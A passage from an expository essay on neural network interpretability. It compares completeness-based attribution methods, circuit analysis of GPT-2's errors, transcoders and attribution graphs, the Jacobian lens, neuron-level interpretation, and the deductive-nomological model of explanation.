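The same problem arises in feature attribution methods, which score each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, for its contribution to one output. Many of these methods satisfy completeness, which means that the scores add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and the model's average output on a baseline of one or more reference inputs. The baseline is often all zeros or a sample of the training data. Completeness is also called conservation or efficiency (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022, *XAI for Transformers*).

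Integrated gradients is a complete method. For a single baseline **b**, the score of feature *j* is

φ<sub>*j*</sub> = (*x*<sub>*j*</sub> − *b*<sub>*j*</sub>) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂<sub>*j*</sub>*f*(**b** + α(**x** − **b**)) dα

The integral averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For the product unit with a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient for *x*<sub>1</sub> rises from 0 to 3 along the line. Its average is 1.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 3. The score of *x*<sub>2</sub> is also 3.

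To compute Shapley values, which come from game theory, we replace the baseline's features with the real ones, one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in output that each feature makes. With the zero baseline, the output stays at 0 until the second factor is replaced and then rises to 6, so each factor again scores 3. With a baseline of (1, 1), both methods give 2 and 3, which add up to 6 − 1 = 5. The scores therefore depend on the baseline as well as on the network and the input.

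Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a network's output among the units of each layer, working backwards, so that the shares in every layer add up to the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and warned that a decomposition that meets this condition need not be unique or meaningful. Their counterexample divides a linear classifier's output in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. If two inputs contribute 5 and −3, the output is 2, and this rule gives them 1.25 and 0.75. These scores add up to the output, but the second input appears to have raised it when it actually lowered it.

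Ali and colleagues adapted relevance propagation to transformers by treating the attention values and the normalisation divisor as constants, using the same *detach* instruction that Golden used three years later. Golden's map is therefore closely related to a complete attribution method, but it keeps a whole matrix for each token, whereas Ali and colleagues compute scores.

### Which conditions narrow the choice?

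One possible condition is that the account should follow the network's own operations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) calls a version of this "nativeness", which requires the variables that get the credit to be part of the computation that produces the output. This condition rules out **M** but allows both Golden's choice and the alternative that freezes **Zx**, because multiplication doesn't distinguish a factor that carries information from one that scales it.

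A stricter condition requires the map to hold over a region of inputs. Two matrices that give the same outputs throughout a region, however small, are the same matrix, so only one matrix can meet this condition for a given region. The bias-free ReLU networks of Mohan and colleagues meet it. The product unit can't, because it isn't linear over any region. The row (3, 0) holds only along the line where *x*<sub>2</sub> is 3, and (0, 2) only along the line where *x*<sub>1</sub> is 2. Golden's map doesn't hold over any region either, and freezing the gates differently would not change that.

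We could also require symmetry, so that two factors that play the same part in a product get the same credit. For the product unit, this selects (1.5, 1) and rules out Golden's choice, which gives one branch all the credit. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) argues for treating the branches differently in an older type of network that also uses gates. It argues that the other factor (the signal) should get all the credit, because a gate is meant to control the flow of information and not to be information itself.

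They tested this on movie reviews by deleting the highest-scoring words from sentences that the network had classified correctly. When the signal got all the credit, the deletions lowered accuracy about as much as deletions guided by the best competing methods. Splitting the credit equally, or in proportion to the sizes of the two factors, worked barely better than deleting words at random. This supports Golden's choice only by analogy, because the gates in the older network stay between 0 and 1, whereas Swish(**Wx**) can be much larger than 1 and so can amplify a signal as well as let it through.

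Equal splitting is symmetric at each step, but its results can also depend on the order of the steps, even when the function and the output stay the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets 12 and the 2 and 3 get 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each.

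The remaining condition, agreement with interventions, is that the account should correctly predict how the output changes when someone changes the input. In the product unit, raising *x*<sub>1</sub> from 2 to 3 adds 3 to the output, and raising *x*<sub>2</sub> from 3 to 4 instead adds 2.

| Row | Sum of credits | Predicted change, *x*<sub>1</sub> raised by 1 (actual: 3) | Predicted change, *x*<sub>2</sub> raised by 1 (actual: 2) |
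|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), *x*<sub>1</sub> frozen | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| (3, 0), *x*<sub>2</sub> frozen | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1), average | 6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (0.92, 1.38), arbitrary matrix | 6 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| (3, 2), ordinary gradient | 12 | 3 | 2 |

The gradient is the only row that gets both changes right and the only one that doesn't add up to the output. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that decompositions explain the output's value, while gradients explain how the output responds to slight changes. The gradient's failure to add up to the output is therefore not a defect.

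Removing a factor altogether leads to the same conflict. Setting either factor to zero lowers the output by 6, so scores that matched both removals would add up to 12 instead of 6. When inputs interact like this, no set of scores can both add up to the output and match the effect of removing each input.

In real transformers, the evidence for freezing attention depends on which intervention is used to test the scores. In experiments by You and colleagues on BERT, an older Google language model, with two sets of movie reviews, scores computed with frozen attention values correlated better with the effect of removing one feature at a time than scores from AttnLRP, a method that also passes credit through the attention values. Freezing helped most in the middle and late layers. AttnLRP did better on tests that delete or insert features in order of their scores. For such tests, Madsen and colleagues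 also require that the model's training cover the altered inputs, since otherwise the test may measure only how the model reacts to unfamiliar inputs.

Golden did try one kind of intervention, which applies the matrices computed for "The Golden Gate" to a new sentence and mixes the result into a middle layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". This shows that the matrices can push a model towards a topic, but not that Golden froze the right factors. The arbitrary matrix for the same phrase, applied to a new sentence, would return a multiple of the vector that led to "Bridge", so it might push the model in the same direction.

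### What a complete score leaves open

Requiring completeness can prevent a method from showing how a model responds to changes in its input, even when nobody disputes how to divide the credit. Suppose a model has one input and we want to know whether raising it from 1 will raise the output. Model A returns *x*. Model B returns 3*x* up to 0.5 and 2 − *x* after that. Both return 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so with a baseline of 0 every complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both models. But raising the input from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

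Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. They consider a user who sees only the attribution scores and has to decide which of two behaviours a model shows when one feature changes by up to some fixed amount. For each behaviour, they take the user's worst-case probability of recognising it, over all the models that show it. The theorem states that these two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, which a coin toss already achieves. It rests on three assumptions:

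- **The method is complete and linear.** Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.
- **The baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood.** Some of the baseline's values for the feature must lie further away than the changes the user is asking about.
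- **The class of possible models is rich enough.** It must include models that show either behaviour near the input and continue as simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

The proof generalises the example of A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score. They adjust what the model does far from the input until the total gives that score.

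A worst-case theorem doesn't show that the scores mislead in a typical case, so the researchers also looked at averages. For a family of one-input models, *ax*<sup>*n*</sup> − *x* with *a* drawn at random, they proved that under certain baselines the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both for deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and for detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

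Despite the theorem, the scores reveal the model's behaviour if the model is linear. The plain gradient, which is not complete, still reliably shows whether an output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. A user who knows more about the data or the training may also be able to rule out the misleading models.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover Golden's map, which has no baseline, depends on how the network computes its function, and contains far more than one score per token. But the example of A and B still applies. With a single input, the only exact linear map is multiplication by *y*/*x*, which is 1 for both models. The Swish unit's frozen multiplier is also such a ratio, since 0.881 is 1.76 divided by 2. With more inputs, a map built from the weights can contain more than a ratio of output to input, but its exactness doesn't guarantee that any of it describes how the output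 would change.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what you want to know and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, the user wants to know whether the output depends on any of ten pixels that might contain a watermark. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs of the model give a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect larger than 1%, with no false alarms.

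## What do circuits and features describe, and what do they leave out?

Most interpretability researchers give up Golden's exact match on one input for a description that holds for many inputs. They look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that carry out a given task, and for features, which are directions or units in a network's activations that stand for recognisable properties. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the "circuits" programme to work from 2020 that described a network as features joined by understandable algorithms. A circuit can give the wrong output on a particular input, so researchers have to measure how well it fits the network, and the result depends heavily on the method they use.

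### How researchers find and test a circuit

The search starts with a task, meaning a set of prompts and a rule that gives the correct answer to each. One of the best-studied tasks is indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", and the correct next word is "Sara". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name on more than 99% of such prompts.

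GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task that they had worked out by hand. It uses 26 of the heads, each at a particular position in the text. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, list them by group:

| Group | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "Courtney" occurs twice |
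| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer later heads away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to an earlier name and raise its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Do a similar job when the name movers are switched off |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

If the circuit is right, these 26 heads should be enough to do the task. To test this, researchers run the prompt through the model and ablate all the other heads, meaning they overwrite those heads' outputs. The 26 heads and all the feed-forward networks still compute from the prompt as usual, so the circuit doesn't explain what the feed-forward networks contribute.

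The researchers must also choose a replacement for the overwritten outputs. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over prompts from the same template with three different names, such as one where Emma gives the bone. No name repeats in those prompts, so the average keeps what the sentences have in common but loses the information the task depends on. Resample ablation uses the output from a single three-name prompt. Optimal ablation uses constants trained to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the full model's.

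A common score then compares average margins. Let *m* be the amount by which the correct name's logit exceeds the other name's, averaged over all prompts:

*F* = (*m*<sub>circuit</sub> − *m*<sub>empty</sub>) / (*m*<sub>model</sub> − *m*<sub>empty</sub>)

*F* is 1 if the circuit favours the correct name by as much as the model does, and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit, in which everything is ablated. The 26 heads score 0.956 under mean ablation but only 0.644 under resample ablation. *F* measures only how closely the circuit matches the model's outputs on average, so a circuit that favours the correct name too strongly on some prompts and too weakly on others can still score close to 1.

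Software can also search for circuits. ACDC removes one connection at a time and leaves it out if the model's output distribution changes by less than a set threshold. EAP-IG saves time by using gradients to estimate the effect of each removal. Edge Pruning puts an adjustable gate on every connection and trains the gates to preserve the output while closing as many of them as possible. As Zhang and colleagues ran them, all three methods search for a circuit that matches the model's full output distribution, whether or not the model's answer is correct.

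### Do circuits reproduce the model's mistakes?

An account of what GPT-2 does should also cover what it does when it gets the answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement with the model separately on prompts that the model answered correctly and on prompts where it failed. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. They ran the circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the others, with these results under mean ablation:

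| Circuit | Size | Agreement where GPT-2 is right | Agreement where GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (average of three runs) | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The test allows only two answers, so when GPT-2 is wrong, a circuit that gives a different answer is right. The manual circuit gets the right name on about 85% of the prompts where GPT-2 fails, so it is a better description of how to do the task than of how GPT-2 does it.

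A single score over all prompts would hide this because errors are rare. The rule "give the name that appears only once" describes no mechanism, yet it would match GPT-2's answer on 99.1% of the test prompts. The manual circuit matches it on about 98.8%, based on the figures in the table.

Changing the type of ablation still leaves circuits reproducing a smaller share of the model's errors than of its correct answers. Under resample ablation, the manual circuit reproduces 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers drops to 91.2%. Under optimal ablation, it reproduces only 10% of the errors. The circuit found by EAP-IG gives the best result on this task, reproducing 51.4% of the errors and 97.8% of the correct answers under resample ablation.

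Zhang and colleagues also found exceptions. In one task, a small transformer with four attention layers and no feed-forward networks predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, choosing from 14 candidates. It fails on about 35% of the test prompts. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. For the manual circuit, switching from mean to resample ablation narrowed the gap between these two rates from 41 points to 8, but mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. A small gap can therefore mean that a circuit reproduces correct answers and errors similarly poorly.

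The researchers then turned to larger models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which answered multiple-choice science questions and, in Llama's case, did subtraction. Errors are much more common on the science questions, so the data used to find a circuit contains many of them. Gemma 2 2B got 38% of the harder questions wrong in that data. Even so, a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

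### Close calls

A sceptic could attribute the gap to nearly equal logits rather than to errors as such. Models tend to make mistakes when two answers have nearly equal logits, and any small disturbance can then change which answer wins. Ablation might change the output more often on errors simply because more of them are close.

To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that had almost the same margin between the top two logits. On some tasks, the difference in margin accounts for the whole gap. For Llama 3.1 8B on the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections agreed with the model on 54.9% of its errors and 80.0% of all its correct answers, but on only 46.7% of the matched correct answers. For Gemma on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained in the larger circuits after matching.

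On the task with Sara and Courtney, a gap remained between how often the circuit reproduced GPT-2's correct answers and how often it reproduced its errors, even when the two were matched on how close the call was. This held for every combination of circuit and ablation type. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers that were close calls and 14.8% of the errors. Close calls can't explain that difference, so in this case the circuit must lack something that makes GPT-2 fail.

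Giving errors more weight in the search helped only partly. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### What the circuit had left out

Zhang and colleagues looked for what was missing by adding heads back to the manual circuit. Each of the 3,574 possible additions was one head at one position in the text. At each step they used gradients to pick promising candidates, then tested those exactly. Their scoring rule rewarded reproducing GPT-2's particular errors and penalised extra size and any loss of more than half a percentage point on correct answers.

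The search ended with 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. It therefore reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers than the original circuit. Adding heads at random in the same pattern reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the researchers had meant to allow.

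The researchers then traced how the added heads change the answer. In "Courtney gave a bone to", the word "bone" should make no difference to who receives it. But some of the added heads carry information from the object to the S-inhibition heads, which then steer the name movers away from "Courtney" less effectively. When the researchers inserted only this altered inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit gave the same wrong answer as GPT-2 on 120 of the 137 prompts. When they replaced the information from the object with information from the same sentence with a snack as the object, the right answer came back on 107. They could not tell which property of the object words matters.

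Another route starts in the first layer, where five heads change the vector at the correct name. The name movers then attend less to that name. Restoring this effect alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

The original circuit does not explain why GPT-2 named the wrong person as the recipient of the bone, because it leaves out the attention heads that read the word "bone". Explaining the error takes 89 head-position pairs instead of 26. Zhang and colleagues treat reproducing the model's errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit, since a circuit could produce the same wrong answers in a different way.

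### More than one circuit for one behaviour

The four circuits for this task also show that more than one circuit can match the same behaviour. All four match GPT-2 on more than 97% of its correct answers, although the EAP-IG circuit has about sixteen times as many connections as the ACDC circuit. The ACDC circuit could be part of the EAP-IG circuit, but they would still be different accounts, because the EAP-IG circuit reproduces over three times as many of GPT-2's errors.

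Part of the reason is that more than one set of heads in the network can perform the task. Backup name movers take over when the main ones are removed, so an experimenter who removes a head and sees no change can't conclude that the head wasn't contributing.

This resembles the problem with exact maps, where many matrices give the same output. But a circuit must use the same parts for every new prompt, so more data can provide evidence against it, as GPT-2's errors did here. A pointwise map can't fail on a second prompt this way, because each prompt gets its own map.

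In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose choosing among rival decompositions by taking the shortest explanation whose error stays within a tolerance set by the user. They also require each part's description to contain enough detail to reconstruct what the part does. Without this requirement, the rule would favour empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of any part of a network but too vague to rebuild the part from.

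### How a network's features are learned

An attention head is a large unit, and the same head can do unrelated things in different texts. Researchers looking for smaller units turned to neurons, the individual numbers inside a feed-forward network, but many of these also responded to several unrelated kinds of input. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to spread each concept over many neurons. If so, the useful units are directions in activation space, which researchers have to find.

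A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that does this. It turns an activation vector **x** into a much longer list of feature activations **f**, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature:

**f** = ReLU(**W**<sub>enc</sub>**x** + **b**),  **x̂** = **W**<sub>dec</sub>**f** + **c**

In the simplest version, training minimises

*L* = |**x** − **x̂**|<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>

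The first term is the reconstruction error, which pushes the autoencoder to preserve everything in **x**. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes it to use few features. Researchers choose the constant λ, which determines how much accuracy to give up for fewer features. They then label a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It reads the input of a feed-forward network and predicts that network's output, so its features can stand in for the computation and not just describe the result. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a version called a cross-layer transcoder at Anthropic. Each of its features reads from one layer and helps to predict the output of the feed-forward networks in that layer and all later ones. Its loss is

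*L* = Σ |**ŷ**<sub>ℓ</sub> − **y**<sub>ℓ</sub>|<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ tanh(*c* |**w**<sub>*i*</sub>| *a*<sub>*i*</sub>)

The first sum runs over the layers ℓ and compares the predicted output **ŷ**<sub>ℓ</sub> with the real one. The second runs over all the features, where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is a feature's activation, **w**<sub>*i*</sub> contains its output weights, and *c* is a constant. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty for a very active feature is only slightly larger than for a moderately active one. If *c*|**w**<sub>*i*</sub>| is 1 for every feature, the penalty is about 1λ for one feature with an activation of 3 and about 3λ for thirty features with activations of 0.1. Without the tanh, it would be 3λ in both cases.

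Ameisen and colleagues trained one such transcoder with 10 million features on a small 18-layer model and another with 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. On average, 88 features were active per token in the small model and 235 in Haiku, or roughly one in 100,000 in each case. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku, and no feature describes what the unreconstructed part does in the network.

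### A general model made exact for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward networks with a transcoder and ran the result as a model, which they call the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. It also left out every token that the original got wrong, so the 50% doesn't show whether the replacement would reproduce the original's mistakes.

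A rate of one half is too low to explain a particular output, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They freeze the attention values and normalisation divisors from the original model's run, as Golden does. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the feed-forward network's output. If the network puts out 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the error term is 0.8. With these changes, every activation and logit matches the original exactly.

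The local replacement model is therefore a mixture. Its features come from training on a great many texts and can turn up again in other prompts, while its error terms and frozen values belong to one prompt only. Because the frozen parts are constants, the effect of one active feature *s* on another feature *t* is a simple product:

*A*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> = *a*<sub>*s*</sub> *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub>

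The activation *a*<sub>*s*</sub> is how strongly *s* is active, and the weight *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> is the sum over all linear paths from *s* to *t*. The effects on *t*, including those from the error terms, add up exactly to *t*'s input before its activation threshold. An attribution graph shows the features as points and these effects as arrows.

One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote that word's first letter, and these lead to features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

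Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the parts that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of points by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. A completeness score measures how much of the important input to each point comes from features that are still in the graph. For a prompt with another acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 points, 0.70 with 55 points (the default setting), and 0.58 with 27 points. Only the full graph with its error terms matches the model exactly, so the pruned graph that a person reads is an approximation.

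### Does an exact match mean the same mechanism?

Ameisen and colleagues warn that an exact match with the original model on a given prompt doesn't show that a transcoder describes the network well, because error terms would make even a bad transcoder match. They therefore test their attribution graphs by changing features inside the original model and checking whether the effects agree with the graphs' arrows.

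For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has separate paths for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku's answer changed from 95 to 98. This fits the graph, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning would suggest 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The researchers caution against overinterpreting the exact numbers.

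Over many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. When the researchers made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Over more layers, the effects in the two models differed more, especially in size. In the case studies, the researchers kept attention fixed while they changed the features, so those tests could not show effects that come from changing where the model attends.

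Different transcoders can give different graphs for the same prompt. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, contains a seven-step path through Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merges these into features at layer 1, so its graph doesn't show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If they do this in the original model, the shorter graph is wrong about the mechanism. Error terms make both graphs match the output exactly, so we can't use that match to tell which is right.

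Some omissions have nothing to do with the quality of the transcoder:

- **Where the model attends.** Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model looked there because "Aunt" had come just before, which is the interesting part.
- **Unexplained remainders.** When someone asked for malware in oddly scrambled capitals, Haiku refused. Nearly all the points for the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.
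- **Features that stay off.** Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which features for familiar names suppress. A graph of active features doesn't show what is missing because something else suppressed it.

Features can also be less general than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku continues with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders gave better reconstructions, but their features were narrower. The researchers deal with this by grouping related features by hand.

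Researchers would prefer one diagram for all prompts, and the fixed weights between features could in principle provide it. But many of those weights join features that are never active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a weight interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They attribute such weights to so many features having to interact through a vector with a limited number of dimensions. A large weight between two features is therefore not enough to show that the model uses the connection.

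### A linear map averaged over prompts

The Jacobian lens also covers many inputs, but without learned units. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average the ordinary Jacobian from that layer's vectors to the final ones:

**J**<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂**h**<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂**h**<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>

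Here **h**<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub> is the vector at layer ℓ and position *t*. The average runs over one thousand prompts, all positions *t*, and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards, so it includes effects on words the model has yet to produce. To read a vector **h** from the middle of the model, the method multiplies it by **J**<sub>ℓ</sub> and then applies the model's own last steps, which turn the result into a ranked list of words.

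Averaging over contexts is meant to cancel out what is particular to one of them. Suppose that strengthening some direction raises the logit of "yes" by 2 in nine contexts out of ten and lowers it by 2 in the tenth, which includes the sentence "Today is opposite day." The average effect is an increase of 1.6, which has the right sign in nine contexts but the wrong size in all ten. Golden's map, by contrast, gives the exact output for the text about opposite day but no information about what usually happens.

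*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* shows that the directions that survive the averaging are those whose effect is large, steady across positions, and similar across contexts. It also proves that these directions can account for an arbitrarily small part of the variation in the model's activations. A prominent word in the lens can therefore reflect only a small part of what the model is computing.

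The lens can still show concepts that appear in neither the input nor the output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model counted, the lens produced words such as "halfway" and "done" for the middle layers. The lens only covers concepts that have a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

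Later tests showed that the results depend on how the Jacobians are averaged. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in a text have very noisy gradients, which spoil the result when every position counts equally. They sorted the activations into clusters, computed a Jacobian for each cluster, and combined these with learned weights. The weighting mostly removed the bad clusters, and the new lens more reliably found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the original lens with the older logit lens, which applies the model's last steps directly to a vector from a middle layer. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, so the benefit of averaging Jacobians may not extend to small, old models.

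### Neurons as the units

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders leave a remainder because they are approximations to the network. The network's own neurons leave none. In models like Llama, a feed-forward network's output is exactly

**y** = Σ *a*<sub>*n*</sub>(**x**) **w**<sub>*n*</sub>

Each neuron *n* has a vector **w**<sub>*n*</sub> that is the same for every text, and an activation *a*<sub>*n*</sub>(**x**) that depends on the input. The sum of these vectors, weighted by their activations, is exact and global. People can use it as an explanation only if they can say in a few words when a neuron is active and what its vector does, and those short descriptions are approximate.

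For years, interpreting individual neurons seemed hopeless. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small language model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field drew the wrong conclusion from this result. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The estimate depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic, and weakly to steam engines, could have one job or two.

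Other researchers have reached compatible results by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the text concerns the Gospel writer, and also when it concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture if you consider only what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

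In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much an account in terms of neurons leaves out. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its feed-forward parts, called experts, for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, then used the descriptions to simulate the neurons' strong activations. Replacing a switched-off neuron with its simulation repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired, and the other 27% was lost in describing the neuron in words.

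That share of active neurons comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. When loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest had to keep 21.5%. But the largest has so many more neurons that it had to keep about twenty times as many. Larger models may therefore need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but accounting for that token still involves many more neurons.

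Some evidence favours learned features over neurons. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder with neurons above an activation threshold, and both transcoders did substantially better on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. Their interpretability scores rated units largely by the texts that activate them, and the texts that activate the "John" neuron look like a jumble. A researcher who looked instead at what the neuron adds to the output would count it as a single, readable part.

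## Is deriving an output from an equation enough to explain it?

A circuit can get an output wrong, whereas the output follows from Golden's map by arithmetic. The most influential twentieth-century theory of explanation, which Hempel and Oppenheim set out in 1948, required a strict deduction of this kind, so an exact decomposition looks like a strong candidate for an explanation. Philosophers call the theory the deductive-nomological model (from *nomos*, Greek for "law") because it requires a deduction from laws.

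Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises. Heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks. Then the mercury warms up too, and it expands more than glass does. Some statements in this account are antecedent conditions, which describe the particular case of a glass tube of mercury put into hot water. The others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The drop and the rise follow from the conditions and the laws together.

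Hempel and Oppenheim list four requirements:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction needs them.
3. Experiment or observation could in principle test the explanans.
4. Every statement in the explanans is true.

They add that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. An explanation is fully adequate only if someone who knew its premises beforehand could have used them to predict the event. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out" is not fully adequate, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

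Golden's map easily meets the first and last requirements, because the matrices and embeddings are correct and multiplying them gives the output up to rounding error. The second requirement is harder to meet.

### Does the equation contain a law?

Suppose a basket contains only red apples. "Every apple in basket *b* at time *t* is red" is true and general in form, but it doesn't explain why any one of the apples is red. Hempel and Oppenheim point out that the sentence refers to a particular object and that its meaning limits it to a finite number of things. They do accept the claim that all sixteen ice cubes in the freezing tray of a particular refrigerator are colder than 10°C, because it follows from wider laws. They therefore distinguish fundamental laws from derivative ones. A fundamental law has universal form and refers to no particular object, even indirectly through a word like "lunar".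 A derivative law may refer to particular objects, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion do, but it must follow from fundamental laws.

Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, adds that laws support counterfactuals, meaning they let us work out what would happen in cases that never occur. Suppose no sphere of gold or enriched uranium has ever had a mass above 100,000 kg. For uranium this is a law, because a few kilograms are enough to start a runaway chain reaction. It is only an accident that no gold sphere has been that large, since someone with enough gold could make one. But Salmon knows of no independent test for whether a statement is a law, and we have to know whether it is one before we can tell whether it supports counterfactuals.

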